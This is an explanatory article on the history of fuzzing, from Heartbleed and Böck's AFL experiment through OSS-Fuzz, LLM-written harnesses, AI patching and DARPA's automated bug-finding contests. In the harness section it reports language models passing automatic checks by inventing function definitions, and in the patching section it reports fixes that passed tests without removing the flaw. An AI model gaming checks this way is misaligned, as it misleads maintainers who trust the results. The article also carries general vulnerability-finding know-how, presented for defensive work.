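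AddressSanitizer stops a program that reads past a reserved block of memory, but it was at first unclear whether it would work on OpenSSL, which keeps used blocks for later instead of returning them to the system. James Kupsch and Barton Miller, whose group had named fuzzing, reported in April 2014 that OpenSSL divided large blocks into smaller ones, which would have hidden the over-read from AddressSanitizer. Wheeler and Chris Rohlf examined the code and concluded that OpenSSL didn't divide blocks this way, and Kupsch and Miller updated their paper. In July, Christopher Celi of NIST confirmed that AddressSanitizer could detect Heartbleed. He sent a malicious heartbeat to a vulnerable version of OpenSSL compiled with the tool, which stopped the program at a read of 65,535 bytes.

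AddressSanitizer had been available since 2012, so people could have detected the error for most of the time the bug existed. But Celi had written the attacking message himself, and nobody had yet shown that a fuzzer without a description of TLS would generate one.

### Böck's experiment

Hanno Böck tried to find Heartbleed by fuzzing and published the result on 7 April 2015, exactly a year after the bug was disclosed. In *How Heartbleed could've been found*, Böck (2015) combined AFL with AddressSanitizer. He needed an unusual harness because AFL at the time could fuzz only programs that read files, whereas heartbeats arrive over a network.

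He wrote a small program that runs two instances of OpenSSL, a client and a server, and passes their messages back and forth without a network. The two carry out a handshake, the exchange that opens a TLS connection, and the program writes each message to a file. This produced six files, the last two of them empty. The program can also replace any one message with the contents of a file, so AFL can supply that message.

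Böck compiled OpenSSL 1.0.1f, the last vulnerable version, with AFL's compiler wrapper and AddressSanitizer. He used a 512-bit key because it made each handshake faster, though it is far too short to be secure. He raised AFL's time limit, since handshakes are slow, and removed its memory limit, since AddressSanitizer reserves many terabytes of address space. He gave AFL the client's first message as its only seed and had it fuzz only that message.

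AFL found its first crash about six hours later. AddressSanitizer reported a 32,768-byte read in `tls1_process_heartbeat` that ran past the end of a 17,736-byte buffer.

Some of his preparations turned out to be unnecessary. He first switched off OpenSSL's own memory management, but the default build gave the same result. He also made the random number generator produce only ones, so that the same input would always take the same path, but this made no noticeable difference to the time. (With only zeros, OpenSSL hung waiting for a different value.)

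The seed was an ordinary opening message, known as a client hello. Its format is so similar to a heartbeat's that AFL may have needed only two changes to reach the bug, although Wheeler had guessed a year earlier that a mutation-based fuzzer would probably need a heartbeat among its seeds. The first byte of a TLS record is 22 for a handshake message and 24 for a heartbeat, and AFL routinely adds small integers to bytes, so it could change one into the other. After the record's header, a client hello has a 1, which means "request" in a heartbeat, and then its own length in three bytes. If the hello is shorter than 256 bytes, the first two of those bytes are zero, and OpenSSL would read them as a payload length of 0. That harmless heartbeat runs new code, so AFL would keep it and mutate it further. Flipping the highest bit of the length then turns 0 into 32,768, the size of the read that AddressSanitizer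 reported. This route is a reconstruction, but it shows how AFL could reach the bug without any information about the heartbeat format.

Under the standard, a receiver should also discard heartbeats that arrive during a handshake, but AddressSanitizer's trace shows OpenSSL processing one while it waited for the client's hello. Attackers could therefore exploit Heartbleed before logging in, and Böck could trigger it by fuzzing only the first message.

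AddressSanitizer would have missed the smaller leaks. A heartbeat with a false payload length of 500 bytes makes OpenSSL read past the end of the message but not past the end of the 17,736-byte buffer, so AddressSanitizer has no invalid access to report, even if the reply contains remnants of earlier messages. This limitation mattered little for Heartbleed because nearly three-quarters of the lengths that fit in two bytes overshoot the buffer, but a larger buffer could have hidden the bug.

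Konstantin Serebryany, one of AddressSanitizer's creators, told Böck that his fuzzer, libFuzzer, found Heartbleed even faster, and LLVM put step-by-step instructions in its manual. In August 2017, Serebryany wrote in reply to Böhme (2017, *AFLGo*) that both libFuzzer and AFL found the bug in under a minute. He ran AFL in persistent mode, which tests many inputs in one process. Without it, he said, AFL spends more than 90% of its time on this code starting new processes. Another user in the discussion ran AFL on a dummy TLS exchange for an hour and 48 minutes without a crash. The same user then found the bug in a little over five minutes with a ready-made harness, which, according to its instructions, should have taken less than ten seconds. These times depend too much on the harness and settings to show how hard Heartbleed was to find.

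Serebryany called Heartbleed a "shallow" bug that existing fuzzers could have found if someone had made sure the code was fuzzed continuously, which is what Google's OSS-Fuzz service does.

### The hindsight objection

The experiment made AFL look good, but Zalewski was wary of it. Zalewski (2015), *Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!*, argues that people looking for a bug they already know about almost inevitably tune the search towards it without noticing. He proposes asking whether someone would have thought of running the tool in this way, on this code, before anyone knew of the bug, and if so, why they hadn't.

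Böck tried not to use anything specific he knew about Heartbleed and chose a setup that someone without that knowledge might also try. He mostly succeeded. Anyone using a file fuzzer on network code has to turn the messages into files somehow, the first message is a natural place to start, and neither his seed nor his settings referred to heartbeats. But he knew there was a serious bug to find, which made the harness worth writing and gave him a reason to keep going if the first few hours produced nothing.

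On the second question, Böck concluded that AFL probably couldn't have found Heartbleed easily at the time of the disclosure. The tool was still little known, early versions needed extra work to support 64-bit programs, and he had failed to get one working with AddressSanitizer. AFL therefore probably would not have passed Zalewski's test in early 2014. By 2015, Böck and Brian Carpenter had separately found the same two bugs by fuzzing OpenSSL with files, but files did not reach the code that handles TLS connections.

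Wheeler (2015), replying in the same discussion, defended the experiment by arguing that wrapping a protocol so that a file fuzzer can test it is a general technique that people had used before, whereas Coverity's byte-swap rule finds only Heartbleed and a few very similar flaws. He also corrected Zalewski's recollection that makers of static analysers had claimed their tools would have found the bug, saying that the reputable ones had admitted that their tools had missed it. Seth Arnold (2015) called Böck's trick clever but doubted that it would scale far beyond the handshakes of a few protocols.

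Codenomicon's discovery fully passes Zalewski's test, because its engineers ran their fuzzer on OpenSSL before the bug was public and without knowing about it. It is therefore better evidence than Böck's experiment that fuzzing could find Heartbleed. However, Codenomicon's kind of fuzzing took more work, because people had to describe both the protocol and what a suspicious reply looks like.

Wheeler accepted that the only way to know how well Böck's method would work was to use it more thoroughly and on more protocols. Böck had already run his harness on the latest OpenSSL code and found nothing so far, but he had not yet tried other protocol versions or extensions.

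## OSS-Fuzz and the continuous fuzzing of more than a thousand projects

By the time Böck published his Heartbleed experiment in April 2015, his harness had found nothing in the latest OpenSSL code, but any code the developers added later would be untested. Continuous fuzzing deals with this by fuzzing a project repeatedly as its code changes. In December 2016 Google began offering it free to widely used open-source projects through a service called OSS-Fuzz. Serebryany, who thought continuous fuzzing would have caught Heartbleed, was among the engineers who reported the service's early results.

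### From a code change to a bug report

To join OSS-Fuzz, a project needs at least one harness and build instructions. Either a maintainer or an outside volunteer can write the harness, according to the *Architecture* page of Google's OSS-Fuzz documentation.

Suppose a developer adds the faulty line from the first section to an image library on Monday. The line multiplies a picture's width by its height and can reserve too little memory. *Raise or Check?* (2026) explains that OSS-Fuzz builds each project once a day by default, so by Tuesday it has compiled the new line, in separate versions for different sanitizers. If the build fails, the service gets no results from the new version. One study of OSS-Fuzz found that 9.41% of builds failed, and *Keeping Fuzzers on Duty* (2026) tries to repair such failures automatically.

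Google's ClusterFuzz system then downloads the build and fuzzes it with libFuzzer, AFL++ and Honggfuzz. Google says its OSS-Fuzz installation has 100,000 virtual machines. ClusterFuzz saves each harness's corpus, so each day's fuzzing starts from the inputs that reached new code in earlier weeks. It regularly removes inputs that no longer add coverage.

ClusterFuzz fetches new builds once a day and fuzzes them continuously, at least for the Chromium browser, according to Chromium's *libFuzzer and ClusterFuzz Integration*. The short daily "sessions" that researchers often describe are therefore better understood as a day's fuzzing of a day's build. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical session length of about 10 minutes, but the page it cites describes CIFuzz, a companion tool that tests a proposed change before the project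 accepts it. In *Continuous Integration*, Google tells projects to give CIFuzz at least 600 seconds.

A fuzzer may hit the same faulty line thousands of times, and developers would soon ignore a service that sent them thousands of reports. Arya and Chang (2019), in *ClusterFuzz*, describe how the system reduces them to one:

1. It compares the type of crash and the top three informative functions in the stack trace (the list of functions that were running at the time) with those of earlier crashes, and drops the duplicates.
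2. It groups crashes whose descriptions are nearly the same, because one bug can crash a program in slightly different places.
3. It shrinks the input to the smallest one that still causes the crash.
4. It searches old builds for the change that introduced the bug, halving the range each time. If the input is harmless in a build from 64 days ago and crashes today's, six tests are enough to find the day.
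5. It files a report if the crash happens reliably. It also reports unreliable crashes if they are very frequent.

The report goes privately to the project's developers, with the small crashing input attached. ClusterFuzz reruns that input daily and closes the report once the input no longer causes a crash. The report becomes public when ClusterFuzz verifies the fix or 90 days after filing, whichever comes first. Google's *Bug Disclosure Guidelines* add a 14-day grace period for developers who have already scheduled a patch. The deadline encourages developers to hurry, because a public report also gives attackers the crashing input.

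In 2019, Arya and Chang could say that ClusterFuzz automated everything except writing harnesses and fixing bugs. Google has since begun to automate both.

### Growth since 2017

After five months, OSS-Fuzz was processing 10 trillion inputs a day. In *OSS-Fuzz*, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, including 264 potential vulnerabilities. Eight of these were in SQLite, which Zalewski had fuzzed two years earlier and whose developers had since set up AFL themselves.

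Google also began paying for harnesses, which its machines needed to fuzz a project's code. It offered $1,000 to a project that joined and up to $20,000 to one whose harnesses covered more than 80% of the code and ran as part of normal testing.

| Date | Projects | Bugs | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 47 | over 1,000 | 264 |
| Late 2019 | over 250 | not given | over 3,500 |
| February 2023 | 850 | 28,000 | over 8,900 |
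| May 2025 | 1,000 | over 50,000 | over 13,000 |

The last row comes from Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, the project's main page, which still gives it as the latest total. The number of projects had reached 1,320 by August 2025, according to *Raise or Check?*

These totals don't show how many bugs attackers could have exploited. ClusterFuzz assumes that every memory corruption is exploitable, because working out what an attacker could do with each bug would take too long at this scale. The early rows count bugs found, while the later ones count bugs that the service helped to identify and fix.

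### What the bugs were

For *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021), Ding and Le Goues collected every public report they could find up to October 2020, which covered 23,907 bugs in 316 projects. They sorted the bugs by the crash type ClusterFuzz had recorded.

About 52% of the bugs mainly threatened availability, meaning an attacker could stop or slow the program but not steal or change data. Timeouts were the most common type, with 4,054 reports. Another 23% were signs of faulty logic, such as integer overflows, which may lead to something worse. About 14% were bad reads that could reveal the contents of memory, as Heartbleed did. Buffer overflows that write to memory, which can let an attacker run commands, made up only 2%, or 438 bugs.

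Ding and Le Goues then searched the CVE catalogue for links to OSS-Fuzz reports and found 98. That far undercounts the serious bugs, because somebody has to request a CVE and many developers apparently didn't. Anyone who judges OSS-Fuzz by its CVEs will therefore miss most of its work, as will security tools that rely on the catalogue to warn their users.

At least 13% of the reported bugs were hard to reproduce, and developers had left 86% of those unfixed. Some were probably not faults in the software. A program might time out, for example, because the machine running it was busy.

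Some bugs also kept the fuzzer from finding others. If a program crashes on almost every input, the fuzzer hardly ever reaches the code beyond the crash. ClusterFuzz labels such bugs "fuzz blockers" and flags them for developers to fix first, but developers took a median of 12 days to fix them, compared with four for other bugs. Removing a blocker can expose a lot of untested code at once, which may be one reason Ding and Le Goues saw discoveries come in bursts separated by long quiet periods.

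### How long the bugs had been there

The same study found that OSS-Fuzz detected bugs a median of five days after they were introduced. Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, found that bugs had a median life of 324 days. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies measured from different starting points.

Ding and Le Goues relied on ClusterFuzz's search through old builds, which cannot go back before a project joined OSS-Fuzz. A ten-year-old bug found on the first day of fuzzing would not count as ten years old, so their figure mainly measures how fast the service catches new mistakes in code it is already fuzzing.

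Keller and colleagues used the projects' own histories to look further back. They started with 44,102 public issues from before 12 March 2022. For each bug, they found the change that fixed it, then traced the repaired lines back to the change that most likely introduced the fault. The 324 days run from the earlier change to the fix. Developers took a median of two days to write a fix once OSS-Fuzz had reported a bug, so a typical bug went unnoticed for most of the time it existed.

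Keller and colleagues could trace only 8,048 issues from introduction to fix, and their method estimates where each bug began. The median is probably a fair indication of scale, but the data don't justify three digits of precision. They compare it with an earlier estimate of 438 days for security bugs in general and suggest that OSS-Fuzz has shortened the time bugs last. That is plausible, though the earlier estimate covered different projects and kinds of bugs.

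Among bugs whose origin was identified, 47% predated the project's use of OSS-Fuzz. Other estimates of the split between old and new bugs vary widely. Arya and Chang said in 2019 that about 40% of the bugs OSS-Fuzz found were regressions, meaning a recent change had broken something. A 2021 study that Shirai and colleagues cite put the share of recently introduced bugs at 77%.

The old bugs also explain why the rate of discoveries fell over time in 532 of the 562 projects. When Keller and colleagues left out the bugs that predated fuzzing, the rate fell in only 278 of 536 projects, or 52%. So fuzzing was clearing a backlog, with little sign that it led developers to make fewer mistakes. But the projects were growing, so a steady number of new bugs could still mean fewer per line of code.

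Keller and colleagues also checked whether OSS-Fuzz finds the kinds of flaws that projects have announced as vulnerabilities. They matched types generously, but only 9.2% of the bugs OSS-Fuzz had found shared a type with any CVE from the same project, so they concluded that fuzzers are far from comprehensive. The percentage doesn't quite support this, because it is a share of the fuzzers' bugs and not of the known vulnerabilities. A better reason is that the projects' CVEs included mistakes in handling passwords and permissions, which rarely make a program crash.

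### The first day of fuzzing

Shirai and colleagues studied what happens as the sessions add up. They chose the 878 projects for which OSS-Fuzz had measured coverage at least 365 times by January 2025, and they analysed about 1.12 million sessions. For each session number *i*, they calculated a detection rate:

*R*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ / *F*ᵢ

Here *F*ᵢ is the number of projects that had an *i*-th session, and *P*ᵢ is the number in which that session found a bug that developers later fixed.

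| Session | Projects in which it found a bug |
|---|---|
| 1st | 36% |
| 2nd | 20% |
| 26th | 4.90% |
| Later sessions (median) | 2.19% |

In more than a third of these projects, the first session found at least one bug that the developers' usual testing and review had missed and that they later fixed. Most of the projects were prominent, and Shirai and colleagues expect that they had been developed more carefully than most software. The true share may be higher, because some developers fuzz their code privately and fix what they find before they join, and because the count leaves out real bugs that nobody fixed.

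Shirai and colleagues gave every bug the same weight, whether it slowed the response to an unusual file or let an attacker take over a computer, so the figure doesn't show that a third of the projects were dangerous to use. Ding and Le Goues's breakdown suggests that the milder kinds are more common, though they did not look at first sessions separately. The figure also doesn't measure how well reviewers find bugs, because nobody knows how closely anyone had read the faulty code.

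Most of these finds were probably familiar kinds of flaws in code that no one had suspected. Sanitizer developers had described invalid reads, integer overflows and memory leaks long before the projects joined OSS-Fuzz. OSS-Fuzz then looked for all of them in all the code its harnesses could reach, a task too tedious for any human reviewer.

In later sessions, at a rate of 2.19% per session and one session a day, fuzzing would still find a bug in an average project on about eight days a year. Some of those bugs are new, and others are old ones that the fuzzer has only just reached, including a few that have survived years of daily fuzzing. A low rate is therefore not evidence that a project is nearly free of bugs.

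Shirai and colleagues also compared bug discoveries with changes in code coverage. Coverage had risen in 51.6% of the sessions that found a bug, but in only 20.6% of those that didn't. More surprisingly, it had fallen in 27.9% of the sessions that found one, compared with 18.4% of the rest. They think large additions to the code explain this, since new code lowers the percentage covered and introduces new bugs.

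The encryption library mbedtls is an example of how fuzzing can fall behind. Over 2,247 coverage reports, the fuzzers ran an almost constant number of lines while the library kept growing, so the share of its code they covered steadily declined. Running the same harnesses for longer would probably not have helped much, so somebody had to write new ones.

### Harnesses written by language models

A harness determines which parts of a project get fuzzed and under what conditions, as *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) points out. Whoever writes one has to know which function to call, what must happen before the call, and how to turn a string of bytes into arguments the function accepts.

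In August 2023, Google started using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to do this work. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) divides a developer's job into five steps: draft a harness, fix any errors that stop it compiling, run it briefly and correct obvious mistakes, run it for longer and work out the cause of any crashes, and fix the vulnerabilities. The model initially did only the first two steps. A program gave it a prompt with some examples, tried to compile the harness it wrote, and returned any error messages so the model could try again.

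By January 2024 this worked for 160 projects, but for many others the model never produced a working harness. It tended to make up details about code that was not in its prompt. Google therefore indexed the projects and put the relevant definitions, cross-references and existing tests in the prompt. It also began using the model for the third and fourth steps. By November 2024 the new harnesses had added coverage of more than 370,000 lines across 272 C and C++ projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434.

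They also found 26 new vulnerabilities. The best known is CVE-2024-9143 in OpenSSL, which OSS-Fuzz had been testing since at least 2017. Google thinks that the flaw had probably been there for two decades and that none of the existing harnesses could have found it.

The flaw is in functions for elliptic curves, which are used in public-key cryptography. Some of these curves need a polynomial as a setting. If a program lets an outsider choose a polynomial whose constant term is zero, OpenSSL can read or write outside an array. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-9143* explains that the certificates websites use cannot trigger this, because their format cannot represent such a polynomial. Only a program that accepts an "exotic" encoding would be at risk. OpenSSL (2024) rated the flaw low severity and didn't issue a special release to fix it.

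So the find is impressive much more for how long the flaw had gone unnoticed than for the harm it prevented. The low risk may well explain the late discovery, since few people had a reason to examine functions that hardly any program exposes to outsiders. A model, however, can write a harness for those functions as readily as for any others.

Another of the 26 vulnerabilities was found in cJSON, a library that reads a common data format. Its developers had already written a harness for one of its functions, but that harness missed the vulnerability. The model exposed it by writing a second harness for the same function. Google explains that a line of code can behave correctly with some settings and fail with others.

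Models also write bad harnesses. *SAFuzz* (2026) criticises those from Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen for often causing false alarms by giving functions inputs that the real program never would. For example, a harness might cause a crash by passing an empty list to a function that requires at least one item.

*Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) examined three such systems, including Google's, on 29 OSS-Fuzz projects. One problem was that models could pass the automatic checks by making up function definitions inside the harness. Such a harness may compile and run without testing any of the project's real code. The study added a check for invented functions, among other improvements, and tested the improved system on 243 real functions. In one-hour tests, more than 78% of the harnesses increased coverage of the function they were meant to test.

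### Automated patches

The fifth step took longer. Each new harness can produce more reports, and the recipients are often volunteers. On 29 July 2026, Google began attaching proposed fixes to the reports. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how OSS-Fuzz passes the details of a crash and the surrounding code to CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind. CodeMender explores several possible causes in parallel and writes a patch for the one it selects. The system then compiles the patched program in isolation and checks that the crash no longer occurs and that the project's functionality tests still pass.

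For now, the service covers only memory-safety vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, and Google engineers review the patches before developers see them. Projects can opt out, and Google sends nothing to those whose rules restrict AI-written code.

Kilian and Ingram argue that fuzzing is still useful now that AI agents can search code for vulnerabilities. Continuous scans of a large project with the strongest models cost more than most projects can afford, and the agents' reports include many false alarms. OSS-Fuzz provides a crashing input for every bug, which they say keeps its false-positive rate near zero. Ding and Le Goues's older data are less favorable, since many of the reports were hard to reproduce, but a developer can at least rerun the input to check a report.

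A patch is harder to check than a crash. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models of mid-2026 write fixes for six serious and complex vulnerabilities. They counted a fix as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered. Few fixes met this standard. Many blocked only some of the routes to the flaw, or passed the tests without removing the cause. The study did not include CodeMender, and the six cases were deliberately difficult. But OSS-Fuzz mainly checks that the original input no longer crashes the program, which would not catch a patch of that kind. Bash's first public fix for Shellshock failed in much the same way.

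## The Cyber Grand Challenge and the AI Cyber Challenge

Nobody knows how many bugs OSS-Fuzz has missed in the code it tests, but someone who plants flaws in a program and then runs a tool on it can easily count the share the tool misses. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has done this on a large scale in two contests between automated systems. The Cyber Grand Challenge ended in 2016 and the AI Cyber Challenge in 2025.

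### The rules in 2016

More than 100 teams entered the first contest, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Each team's machine had to find, prove and patch flaws without human help. DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) describes the targets as "custom, never-before-analyzed software". GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, written by members of the team that came second, counts 82 programs in the final and 131 in the qualifying round of June 2015. The programs were network services for a simplified operating system that allowed only seven kinds of request.

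Every machine ran its own copy of each service and attacked its rivals' copies. Davidson, in *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, gives the score for one service in one round:

100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke the service or slowed it down. Security was 2 if no rival proved a flaw in the machine's copy, and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 + *n*/6, where *n* is the number of the six rivals whose copies the machine broke into. A machine that kept a service working perfectly, held off every attack and broke into three rivals' copies scored 100 × 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 300.

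To prove a vulnerability in the final, a machine had to either control at least 20 bits of the address of the program's next instruction and 20 bits of another register, or read four bytes from a page of random data in the program's memory. A crash alone did not count. These tests could detect a leak that caused no crash, and no one had to specify where the flaw was.

Crashing a program was sometimes much easier than producing a proof. Dustin Fraze describes a planted flaw in a dice game that stores its rolls in a fixed-size array and corrupts memory after 16 rounds. A fuzzer could probably crash the game easily, but the values that overwrite memory come from a random number generator seeded from the player's name, so an attacker can choose them only indirectly.

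### How Mayhem combined fuzzing with symbolic execution

The winner was Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. Mayhem combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which works out an input that will send a program down a chosen path.

Suppose a program reads a 32-bit number *x*, continues only if *x* is greater than 100, and crashes if 3*x* + 7 equals 1,000. A symbolic executor leaves *x* unknown and collects the conditions along the path to the crash:

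1. *x* > 100
2. 3*x* + 7 = 1,000

It passes both conditions to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy them, and gets back 331. It then replaces "equals" with "does not equal" and solves again to explore the other side of the second branch. A fuzzer would have as much trouble finding 331 as AFL had with the four-byte marker, because a near miss such as 330 reaches no new code.

Symbolic execution can face too many paths to explore. A program that checks whether each of 40 characters is a digit, with a separate branch for each, has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible paths. The solver is also slow. ForAllSecure says a fuzzer can run hundreds of tests a second, while symbolic execution can take seconds or longer per test.

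The two methods therefore work well when they alternate. *Driller* (2016), which describes another such combination, compares a program to a set of compartments separated by difficult checks. The fuzzer explores one compartment using little computation until it gets stuck at a check. Symbolic execution solves that check, and the fuzzer uses the solution as a seed for exploring the next compartment.

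*The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) reports that Mayhem found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing and 33% by symbolic execution. Brumley, ForAllSecure's chief executive, adds that these figures count only the technique that finally found each bug. Often the symbolic executor had reached a promising part of the code first, and the fuzzer found the bug from there. The logs in Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) show similar handovers. Most of the crashes Trail of Bits found began with recorded network traffic, which went from the fuzzer to a symbolic executor and back.

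That traffic gave the machines plenty of valid seeds, because DARPA required the author of every program to supply a generator that could produce millions of sample sessions. But people still had to work out how to use the seeds. In one practice program, the server gives each user a random code to log in with. A recorded session contains an old code, so replaying it produces only an error, and AFL would discard nearly all the recordings as uninteresting. GrammaTech's team modified its version of AFL to look for text that the user had repeated back to the server and replace it with text from the server's new reply.

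### Recreated bugs and a reported surprise

DARPA also planted imitations of famous flaws. One imitated the bug behind SQL Slammer, a worm that hit 75,000 computers in under ten minutes in 2003. According to Dark Reading, a security news site, six of the seven machines patched that flaw and six proved it. Six machines also patched the imitation of Heartbleed, but only one proved it.

The one proof is the only firm evidence that a machine found Heartbleed. The six patches don't show this, because a machine can add safety checks throughout a program without knowing where the flaw is. Brumley says Mayhem did this routinely. In the qualifying round, Trail of Bits' system found flaws in 65 programs but successfully patched 94, because its general-purpose checks also fixed bugs that its search had missed.

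TechBeacon reports that the runner-up, Xandra, found a bug the contest's designers did not know about. Neither GrammaTech's article nor Davidson's slides, both from Xandra's team, mention it. The closest thing to a first-hand source is *DARPA CGC Recap*, an April 2017 mailing-list message signed "Chris", whose writer knew of forthcoming contest data and papers. It reports that the machines proved vulnerabilities in 20 programs, at least five of which had unintended ones, but it does not credit a particular machine. The Xandra story is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, though there is better evidence that the machines found unplanted flaws.

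Most of the flaws found in the final were stack overflows, a type programmers had known about for decades. The unplanted flaws were probably familiar mistakes too, made by people concentrating on planting a different one in the same program.

### What the 2016 machines missed

If the message and GrammaTech's count refer to the same set of programs, the seven machines together proved a flaw in 20 of 82, or 24%. They may have found other flaws that they could not prove. In the qualifying round, where a crash was enough to prove a flaw, Trail of Bits' system found flaws in half of the 131 programs in 24 hours, and only one other system found more.

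These were easier targets than real software. According to the Department of War's website, Mike Walker, who ran the contest for DARPA, said the machines used a huge amount of computing power on small example services, and that the bugs were less complex than real ones.

The final rankings were also a poor measure of how well the machines found flaws. Davidson ranks Mayhem first of the seven for availability but only sixth for proving flaws. According to *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017), its team's account, Mechanical Phish made more successful exploits than any other machine but finished third. Mayhem did nothing for roughly the last 30 of the 96 rounds because data reached it too slowly, yet it kept scoring for services that still worked. A rough calculation from the published scores suggests that a machine that did nothing in any round would have come third.

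Mayhem then played against 14 human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference. Walker had predicted that any result except last place "would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem came last with 72,047 points, against 113,555 for the winners, though Brumley notes that it was ahead of some teams for two of the three days. He thinks people had the advantage of creativity, since a machine looks only for the kinds of flaw it has been programmed to look for. His example is the timing attack, which infers something about a secret from how long a program takes to answer. Somebody had to invent it before anyone could program a machine to search for it.

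### The AI Cyber Challenge

In the second contest, DARPA planted flaws in real open-source projects such as curl, Wireshark and systemd. The teams could now use large language models. DARPA (2024) reported that the teams' systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 at the semifinal in August 2024. They also found one real bug in SQLite, which Zalewski and OSS-Fuzz had both fuzzed years earlier.

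Seven teams reached the AI Cyber Challenge final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that ran for about 143 hours with no human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit. Some tasks covered a whole project and others a recent change to one. The projects came with harnesses from OSS-Fuzz, so the systems did not have to write their own.

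DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, six in C code and 12 in Java, and supplied 11 patches for them. The later study by Zhang and colleagues lists 25 real flaws and 12 patches. In at least ten of the 25, a Java program ran out of memory or stack space. Two others were buffer overflows in curl and Wireshark.

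DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. That comparison is generous because, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a "task" could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on someone else's bug report, or a bundle linking such items. The teams spent a total of about $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing the total by the 54 planted and 18 real flaws gives about $5,000 per flaw, though that includes the cost of patching and of seven teams searching the same code.

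### What the fuzzers and the language models each found

Zhang and colleagues, who include members of the winning team, tested how many of the planted flaws ordinary fuzzing could have found alone. They ran several fuzzers in parallel for up to six hours, with 16 processor cores per harness, and repeated the test three times. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C, but only four of the 23 in Java. The test favoured the fuzzers because it used only the harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, while the contestants had to choose among as many as 55 harnesses in one project.

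The contestants' systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzing missed. Triggering some of them required a valid PDF containing a form, or text that matched a particular pattern after decoding. A language model can read the code that checks for these and write a short script to build a suitable input. If the input didn't trigger the flaw, most systems could pass it to a fuzzer as a seed, much as Mayhem's symbolic executor did.

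Zhang and colleagues credit the 22 mainly to language models, but this is an inference, because the contest's logs were too incomplete to trace most finds to one technique. Nearly all the teams already had parallel fuzzing, and few had improved it by means other than language models. One team, Fuzzing Brain, added only language models to it and still found several of the 22. Symbolic execution had become marginal. Only the winning system, Atlantis, used a form of it, and *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that this produced 1.7% of the system's results.

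Together with DARPA's total of 54, these figures imply that neither the fuzzers nor the contestants found seven of the planted flaws, and that the contestants missed two more that ordinary fuzzing could find. Two of the hardest flaws were in curl, where the input had to pass through calculations, such as AES encryption, that the models kept getting wrong. Others were in the PDF library PDFBox, where six flaws shared a harness and an easy one kept stalling the program before the systems could reach those behind it.

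Some teams had the right input but failed to recognise it. One flaw in systemd crashes the program only on the second run, so systems that tested each input once discarded valid proofs. Another flaw, an integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d, needs a sanitizer other than AddressSanitizer, and only Trail of Bits' system handled it correctly. Two of the leading systems also stopped working partway through the final. No single system matched the 86%, which is the combined result of seven systems, some of them broken for much of the time.

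### What planted flaws measure

A list of discovered flaws doesn't show how many were missed. The 25 real flaws the systems found could be nearly all the ones in those projects or a tiny fraction. The organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, so they could calculate that the systems had missed nine of 63, or 14%.

There are several reasons to doubt that planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones, so the 86% rate may not apply to the real flaws. If it did, there would have been only about 29 real flaws in 54 million lines of code, and the systems would have missed only four. That is very hard to believe of projects in which daily fuzzing often keeps turning up bugs for years.

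OSS-Fuzz had already tested many of these projects, and their developers had fixed much of what it found. The natural flaws that remained were mostly ones fuzzing had missed, whereas the planted flaws were new to every fuzzer. The organisers also made some of the planted flaws easy to find on purpose. For example, they wanted most of the ones in Wireshark to test patching and the sorting of duplicates, so they chose flaws a fuzzer could find.

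Planted flaws can also come with clues to their presence. Of the 22 that ordinary fuzzing missed, 15 were in tasks that showed the systems a recent change to the code. The changes with a planted flaw were 163 to 1,407 lines long, while those without one ran from 3,200 to over a million. The systems therefore had much less code to search when a flaw had been planted, though no one has shown that any of them exploited the difference in length. A few planted flaws were back doors marked with the word "flag".

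Others may have been harder than natural flaws, because few programmers would accidentally hide a bug behind AES encryption. The bias therefore doesn't all go in one direction. DARPA's comparison of 86% in the final with 37% in the semifinal has a similar problem, because the organisers changed the projects, the flaws and some of the rules between the two rounds.

The organisers modelled most of the planted flaws on past bugs. This was a sensible way to make them realistic, but the 86% therefore applies to kinds of flaw that people already knew about. Nobody can plant a flaw of a kind no one has thought of, so a contest like this cannot measure how often a search would miss such flaws.

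### Running the systems on real projects

All seven teams released their systems, but few people could use them. Atlantis needed more than 20 cloud machines, on a platform that DARPA's organisers had since shut down. Chin and colleagues adapted Atlantis's main bug-finding parts to run on a single computer and tested them on eight OSS-Fuzz projects, with 24 hours and a $50 language-model budget for each. They found ten previously unknown bugs, including three of high severity. By the time the paper appeared in March 2026, maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed a fourth, and not replied about the other six.

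DARPA also offered the finalists up to $10,000 per project to find and fix flaws in important software. That effort ended in March 2026, after the teams found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

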